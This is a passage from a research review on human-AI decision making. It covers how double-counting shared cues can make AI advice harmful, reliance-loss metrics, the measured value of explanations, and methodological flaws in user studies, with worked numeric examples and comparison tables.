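*Correlation neglect* means treating the two estimates as independent although they share cues. The person knows how reliable each estimate is and weights them accordingly, and their only error is ignoring the shared cues.

Suppose the manager has nine cues about ice cream sales, such as last week's sales and the weather forecast. The AI has four, three of which the manager also has, so λ is 0.75. Each cue has a typical error of 20 ice creams. Demand is normally about 100 and also typically varies by 20, so the normal level counts as one more cue.

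One week, the three cues that the manager and the AI share point to sales of 120, and the manager's other cues point to 100. The manager's own forecast is (3 × 120 + 7 × 100)/10 = 106. The AI's fourth cue also points to 100, so its advice, the average of its four cues, is 115. A manager who treats this advice as independent counts the shared cues twice and raises the forecast to (6 × 120 + 8 × 100)/14 = 108.6, even though the only new evidence, the AI's fourth cue, was a reason to lower it.

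The table also shows the average squared error over many such weeks, whatever the cues happen to indicate.

| How the manager uses the advice | Forecast this week | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 106.0 | 40.0 |
| Treats it as independent | 108.6 | 40.8 |
| Weights the two estimates correctly, allowing for overlap | 107.1 | 38.7 |
| Learns what the new cue is and adds only that | 105.5 | 36.4 |

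Although the advice contains useful information, it makes the forecasts of a manager who neglects the overlap slightly worse. The last row goes beyond Amin and colleagues' calculation, in which even an ideal decision-maker sees only the two overall estimates. Someone who knows the individual cues can do better, so an explanation can help.

### When informative advice does harm

The theory gives the average squared error of a person with correlation neglect as

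$$\frac{\tau_0+\tau_H+(1+2\lambda)\,\tau_A}{(\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A)^2}$$

Each τ is a *precision*, the inverse of a variance. Measured in cues, the precision is 1 for the normal level (τ₀), 9 for the manager (τ_H) and 4 for the AI (τ_A). If λ is zero, the formula reduces to one divided by the sum of the precisions, which is the error when the estimates are independent. Any overlap increases this error. With the example's numbers, the formula gives 20/196, or about 0.102. Multiplying this by 400, the variance of one cue, gives 40.8.

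If no more than half of the AI's cues are shared, its advice always helps. Above one half, it helps only if

$$\tau_A>(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$$

In the example, the threshold is five cues, and the AI has four. An AI with eight cues, six of them shared, would have the same overlap but reduce the manager's error to 37.0. With more than about 11 cues at the same overlap, the AI alone would do better than the manager with its advice. At this overlap, the manager and the AI together therefore do better than either alone only when the AI has between five and about 11 cues. If the overlap exceeded 95%, there would be no such range.

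By the formula, double counting can raise a person's squared error by at most 12.5% compared with working alone, and by at most about 4% when the overlap is 75%. The improvement that people miss is usually larger than this harm. In the example, double counting leaves the manager's error 0.8 higher than ignoring the advice would, but 4.4 higher than learning the new cue would.

As already described for chest X-rays, radiologists seem to make this mistake and also give the AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, in a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), conclude that unless someone can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

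Correcting only one of the two mistakes could make the forecasts worse, because the mistakes partly cancel each other out. If the manager in the example neglected the overlap but gave the advice only half the weight it seemed to deserve, the average squared error would be 38.9, which is better than ignoring the advice. Training that persuaded the manager to give it the full weight it seemed to deserve would raise the error to 40.8. People who are advised to trust the AI more should therefore also be told what it shares with their own judgement.

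### Explanations that could correct double counting

An ordinary feature attribution might be enough in the example. SHAP would show that each of the three shared cues raised the AI's estimate by 5 and that the new cue did not change it. A manager who recognised the shared cues would see that the whole increase from 100 to 115 came from evidence they had already considered. But an ordinary attribution does not mark which features are familiar, so the manager has to work that out without help. ILIV-SHAP would not reliably mark them either, since it can give credit to features the person already knows.

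A display could instead divide the estimate into a part based on cues the person also used and a part based on cues new to them. Feature disclosure is a simple version of this if people know which facts they used themselves. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss. Such a system would show the manager how much to adjust their own forecast, rather than giving a second complete forecast as an ordinary system does.

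This is the remedy that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested, with the starting point reversed. Their participants started from the advice and added only what the model lacked, while a manager with a residual forecast would start from their own judgement and add only what that judgement lacked. In both cases the person avoids averaging two complete forecasts that share much of their evidence. But the manager would have to understand that the displayed number is an adjustment, because averaging it with a sales forecast would be a serious error.

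ComplLLM addresses a related mistake by listing findings that the recommendation missed. Doctors can use such a list to see which parts of a report they can safely add to a risk estimate, but it doesn't show which parts of the estimate they had already worked out for themselves.

### What the theory takes for granted

The exact thresholds depend on normal distributions, squared error and equally reliable cues, although Amin and colleagues show that part of the theory also holds when the cues differ moderately in reliability. The behavioural assumptions are more questionable, namely that people know exactly how reliable both estimates are but don't know that they overlap. The radiologists also misjudged how much weight to give the AI, and a doctor who knows that the AI read the same X-ray may allow for some of the overlap.

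Holstein and colleagues looked for double counting and did not find it. The type of heating predicted price well on its own, but it added less than one percentage point to the model's accuracy because the other facts already captured most of the same information. Participants who counted that information twice would have given heating too much weight, but only 4% mentioned using it at all. The test was weak, since 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating and people had little reason to notice it.

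The theory also assumes that overlap stays constant as AI improves, because a better AI draws more cues at random from the same pool, though a new sensor or source of data could change the pool. From this assumption, Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform people with AI advice unless people learn to use the advice better. But the AI can run out of new cues before then. In the theory, if overlap is low enough for complementary performance, the AI must have more cues than the person before it does better alone than the person does with its advice. This never happens if the person has more cues than the AI can ever reach, as someone with a lot of private information may.

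Nobody has yet measured the overlap coefficient, λ, in a real task, and Amin and colleagues leave this to future work. Researchers cannot count the cues in a manager's head, but they may be able to estimate λ from first-round judgements, advice and outcomes. In the theory, λ also equals the covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, divided by the variance of the person's errors. Random noise in people's answers would increase that variance and make the overlap look smaller than it is.

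## How the experiments compare, and what each design can show

The experiments measured different things, so it is hard to rank the methods by their results. For example, a smaller error in house-price estimates is a poor guide to how well people would later decide without advice. The table compares what each method shows people, whose judgements it uses and how the researchers measured success.

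| Method and task | What it tells the person | Data on human judgement | Measure of success | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILIV-SHAP, house prices | What the model adds | Other people's guesses | Smaller error than in the first round | SHAP, no explanation |
| ComplLLM, toxic conversations | What the text adds to a recommendation | Ratings by one group of annotators | Accuracy | Recommendation only, other signals, direct prediction |
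| Predicted contrast, exercise choice | Why the advice beats a likely choice | Other people's choices | Later accuracy without advice | Ordinary explanation, other contrasts, no advice |
| Altered attributions, four tasks | Whatever favours a target decision | Other people's decisions | Accuracy, or unfairness | SHAP, LIME |
| Selected analyses, income and reoffending | Arguments for a target decision | Other people's decisions | Accuracy | Recommendation only, other selections |
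| Trained explanations, AI-written posts and party of speaker | What to look for | Other people's decisions | Accuracy | No explanation, other training methods |
| Feature disclosure, demand | What the person may add | None | Forecast error | Advice without disclosure |
| Repeated reminders, house prices | What the person may add | None | Closeness to the true price, relative to the model | One disclosure, none |

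Most methods that use data on human judgement describe a group rather than the individual user. The exception is a condition in which Buçinca and colleagues contrasted the advice with the participant's first choice. Disclosure, as in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describes only the model, so it requires no data on human judgement.

### Relying too much, and relying in the wrong cases

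Over-reliance usually means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Casolin and colleagues describe later measures that also use the first-round judgement, such as how often people with a wrong first answer switch to correct advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by the outcome, because people don't know it when they decide. If a model is right 80% of the time on some kind of case and the person is right less often, accepting the model's advice is the best choice even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

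They define the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the advice:

$$\gamma=\Pr[\text{final decision}=\text{advice}\mid\text{advice}\neq\text{first-round judgement}]$$

An invented example shows how they divide a person's losses. Suppose a person and a model each judge 100 yes-or-no cases. They agree on 60 and are right in 48 of those. They disagree on 20 routine cases and 20 unusual ones. The model is right in 16 of the routine disagreements and 6 of the unusual ones, and the person is right in the rest.

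| Who decides | Routine cases: model followed | Unusual cases: model followed | Correct out of 100, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, always | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| An ideal decision-maker | 20 | 0 | 78 |
| An ideal decision-maker who must follow the model 30 times | 20 | 10 | 74 |
| The person | 15 | 15 | 69 |

The person alone would get 66 right and the model would get 70, so the better fixed policy is always to follow the model. That policy's score is the *rational baseline*. The rational benchmark is 78, the score of someone who knows how often each side is right in each kind of case.

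The person follows the model in 30 of the 40 disagreements, a reliance level of 75%, whereas the ideal level is 50%. An ideal decision-maker with the person's reliance level would get 74 right. The *reliance loss* is 78 − 74 = 4 answers. The *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the model in the wrong cases, is 74 − 69 = 5 answers. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the eight answers between baseline and benchmark, giving 0.5 and 0.625.

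Even the ideal decision-maker accepts four wrong recommendations and rejects six correct ones. The usual definition would count all ten as mistakes.

The reliance loss does not measure what the person would gain by trusting the model less. If they followed the model in half of the disagreements but still could not tell routine cases from unusual ones, they would get 68 right, one fewer than before. They would get the full benefit of the ideal reliance level only if they also followed the model in the right cases.

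The researchers re-analysed three experiments. On Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, people followed the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would, as Bansal's team had suspected. But this reduced their performance very little, and most of their loss came from following the model on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained little by consulting them. Complementary performance was therefore hardly possible with any explanation.

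The estimated discrimination losses may be too large. Almost every text is unique, and in the main analysis the researchers scored the ideal decision-maker on the same answers it had learned from, which is close to letting it choose with hindsight. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar texts.

The framework also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the model's. It does not fit tasks such as estimating house prices or forecasting demand, where people can settle on a number in between.

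### How much an explanation could help

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues propose that researchers estimate how much an explanation could help before they test it on people. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Ordering the biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping it scores a fixed amount, 0.5 in their demonstration, so the doctor should order the biopsy when the chance of disease is above 50%.

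In an invented example, 40% of patients have the disease. Someone who knows nothing about individual patients should never order a biopsy, and will average 0.5. An X-ray divides patients into two equal groups, with risks of 70% and 10%. Ordering a biopsy for everyone in the high-risk group raises the average to 0.6. The difference of 0.1 is the *theoretic value of explanation*. It depends on the decision and the available features, not on any particular explanation, so a low value means the researchers need a different task.

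Suppose the doctor already orders a biopsy for a random half of the high-risk group and averages 0.55. The remaining 0.05 the doctor could gain is the *human-complementary value*. If an explanation leads the doctor to order biopsies for another 10% of all patients, all from the high-risk group, the average rises by 0.02, which is 40% of that possible gain. This increase is the *behavioral value*, which researchers measure by randomly choosing who sees the explanation.

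People may beat this benchmark when they know things that aren't in the features. In that case, the researchers also give the ideal decision-maker people's unaided decisions.

On real chest X-rays, the researchers estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. The human judgements were biopsy decisions that the researchers derived from radiologists' reports with a rule-based program, as in the ACIV analysis. No doctor had made these decisions, and deriving them this way loses detail. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, as if the human judgements contained almost no useful information.

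They also applied the measures to two earlier experiments. In the one on the sentiment of product reviews, most explanations offered almost no information that people's decisions lacked, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Researchers could have predicted this from a pilot study without explanations. In the one on fake hotel reviews, explanations offered more of this information, and highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over the prediction alone.

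In another demonstration, a language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human decision-maker. It judged whether a network's training data had included toxic comments, using features that an interpretability tool had found inside the network. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, yet accuracy improved by two points with three features and by four points with five. Information that adds little for an ideal decision-maker may therefore still help a less capable one.

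The framework conflicts with Fok and Weld's view that an explanation must let people verify the advice. Guo and colleagues reply that knowing a model's overall accuracy doesn't let people verify any single answer but can still help them decide when to use their own knowledge. In the hotel experiment, people who learned the model's accuracy did better than people who saw highlighted words.

In the house-price experiment, Guo and colleagues estimated that the information the low-ACIV model added to people's guesses could reduce error by 2.00 percentage points, but participants with that model improved by about six points. By this estimate, about four of the six points came from something else, such as correcting guesses that were generally too high.

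### What participants need to know

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, 2024) argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if participants had enough information to find the best decision. Participants need to know their options, the possible outcomes and the scoring rule. They also need the probability of each outcome, or enough information to work it out, such as a sample of past cases with their outcomes.

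In one of their examples, people decide whether to book a flight after seeing a model's prediction and its confidence. Suppose the model makes predictions for 100 flights, each with 80% confidence. It predicts that 80 will be on time, and 72 of those are. It predicts that the other 20 will be late, and eight of those are. The model is right 80% of the time overall, but when it predicts a delay, the flight will probably be on time. Participants who trust the 80% and refuse to book will appear to over-rely on the model, although they made reasonable use of what the researchers told them.

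Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021 and found that their requirement applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten gave participants enough information, and three of those did so only in some conditions. Only seven consistently used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers. The house-price experiment would not have met this standard, because it rewarded low squared error but reported percentage error.

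One objection is that participants can use everyday knowledge, such as which flights tend to be late. Hullman and colleagues answer that the experiment then also tests whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. Another objection is that people are not rational. Hullman and colleagues reply that the ideal decision-maker is a standard of comparison, not a description of how people behave.

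Their argument does not invalidate most of the comparisons in the table. Even if participants lacked some information, a randomised experiment can show that one display leads to more accurate answers than another, though it cannot show that people in either group decided badly.

Berger and colleagues suggest that experiments have made human-AI teams look worse than they need to. The typical experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis had one session, no practice, about 30 cases and no feedback. In three studies with data on each case, people learned to follow a better model only when they had informative signals. But feedback supplies missing information slowly. Hullman and colleagues note that people learn little from any single case, so experiments that use feedback need many cases.

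### Asking for a judgement first

Asking people for a judgement before they see the advice lets researchers see what the advice changed, but it can also change how people use the advice. In an experiment on predicting rearrest by Fogliato and colleagues, some participants saw the advice immediately and others first recorded their own prediction. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that people who judged first were closer to the right amount of reliance overall (a lower reliance loss) but slightly worse at choosing which cases to rely on the advice for (a higher discrimination loss).

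Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who made their own judgement before seeing advice accepted wrong advice less often but disliked the procedure. The house-price and photograph experiments both asked for a first estimate, so their results may not hold where advice appears immediately.

Neither experiment had a group that revised its estimates without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the same house. This does not affect comparisons between displays, because every group had that second look. Researchers can collect judgements from other people instead of asking participants for a first judgement, as both teams did for the ILIV-SHAP highlights and the predicted contrasts.

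### Better than the person, or better than the model

The house-price experiment measured the gain over the person alone, which shows whether the advice was useful. The reminder and photograph experiments measured the gain over the model alone, which shows whether it was worth involving a person.

In the moderation study in *ComplLLM*, the 232 participants were right 60.9% of the time with ComplLLM's signals and between 48% and 50% of the time in the other three conditions, including the one with a direct prediction. The researchers conclude that people may need information in a readable form to benefit from it. But participants in every condition saw the original recommendation, which matched the correct label in 84.7% of cases in the full test data. Unless the 28 conversations in the study were much harder than usual, participants would have done far better by copying the recommendation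 than they did with any display. Interpreting the result requires knowing how accurate the recommendation and the direct prediction were on those 28 conversations.

Another option is to divide the cases between the person and the model. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to let the model decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. A company considering a new explanation should therefore compare it with this policy too. The house-price, moderation and exercise experiments did not make that comparison.

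### Highlights without information

Lai and Tan showed some participants highlights on random words, a control that the house-price experiment lacked. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, random highlights raised accuracy by seven percentage points over the prediction alone (interval 3 to 10), compared with ten for genuine highlights (7 to 13). Because random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, most of the benefit of the genuine ones may have come from making people more willing to follow a model that was much better at the task than they were.

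The highlighting threshold in the house-price experiment is another reason to include a control with random highlights, which would show whether the position of the highlights mattered. A feature was highlighted only if its ILIV-SHAP score reached 750 million squared dollars, equivalent to 25 cents of the participant's bonus, but the high-ACIV model's whole estimate added only 650 million on average. Highlights may have appeared mainly on houses where the estimate was unusually valuable, or they may have appeared because ILIV-SHAP assigns value to features that people already take into account.

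The exercise experiment used random contrasts as a comparable control. The alternative signals in the moderation study served a similar purpose, although they also came from a method for finding useful information.

### Artificial gaps and professional knowledge

In the house-price, photograph and reminder experiments, the researchers disguised or withheld facts so that the model and the person had different information. The results therefore do not show how often models and professionals have different information in practice.

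*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examines this question among college advisers who use an algorithm in their work. It tests whether the advisers use information that the algorithm lacks, without assuming that they maximise a known payoff. The setting is more realistic, but the results are harder to compare with a benchmark because researchers cannot easily list everything an adviser knows about a student or define a single score for good advice.

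Most participants in the table's experiments were lay people. Professionals may have more knowledge that the model lacks, but they do not necessarily combine it well with the model's advice. The radiologists in the study quoted by Marginal Revolution fell well short of the ideal decision-maker. In the fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people underused the AI's predictions, more because they overestimated their own judgement than because they underestimated the AI. An explanation that only makes the model seem more trustworthy would not correct this overconfidence.

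Predicted contrasts, like ILIV-SHAP, would need new data before professionals could use them. Feature disclosure would transfer more easily.

### Repeated answers

Participants usually judge many cases, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If *n* people each give *m* answers, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, the answers contain about as much information as this number of independent ones:

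$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In the moderation study, 232 people gave seven answers in each condition, or 1,624 in total. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, these would be worth about 1,015 independent answers.

Buçinca and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing one average score per participant. The house-price and moderation studies used *hierarchical models*, which estimate differences between people along with the effect of the display. Such a model must include every difference that matters. The published house-price model included differences in the size of people's errors, but not in how much the advice helped them.

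Cases also need to vary. Participants in the house-price experiment judged houses from a pool of 733. If everyone in the moderation study saw the same 28 conversations, recruiting more people would not show whether the signals help with other conversations. Participants in the moderation study also saw all four displays, so what they learned from one may have affected their answers with the next.

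Exclusions can also distort a comparison. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people whose accuracy was below 20%, but only if they had received AI help. This probably made the groups with advice look somewhat better compared with the group without it. The comparison between predicted contrasts and ordinary explanations is safer because the same rule applied to both groups.
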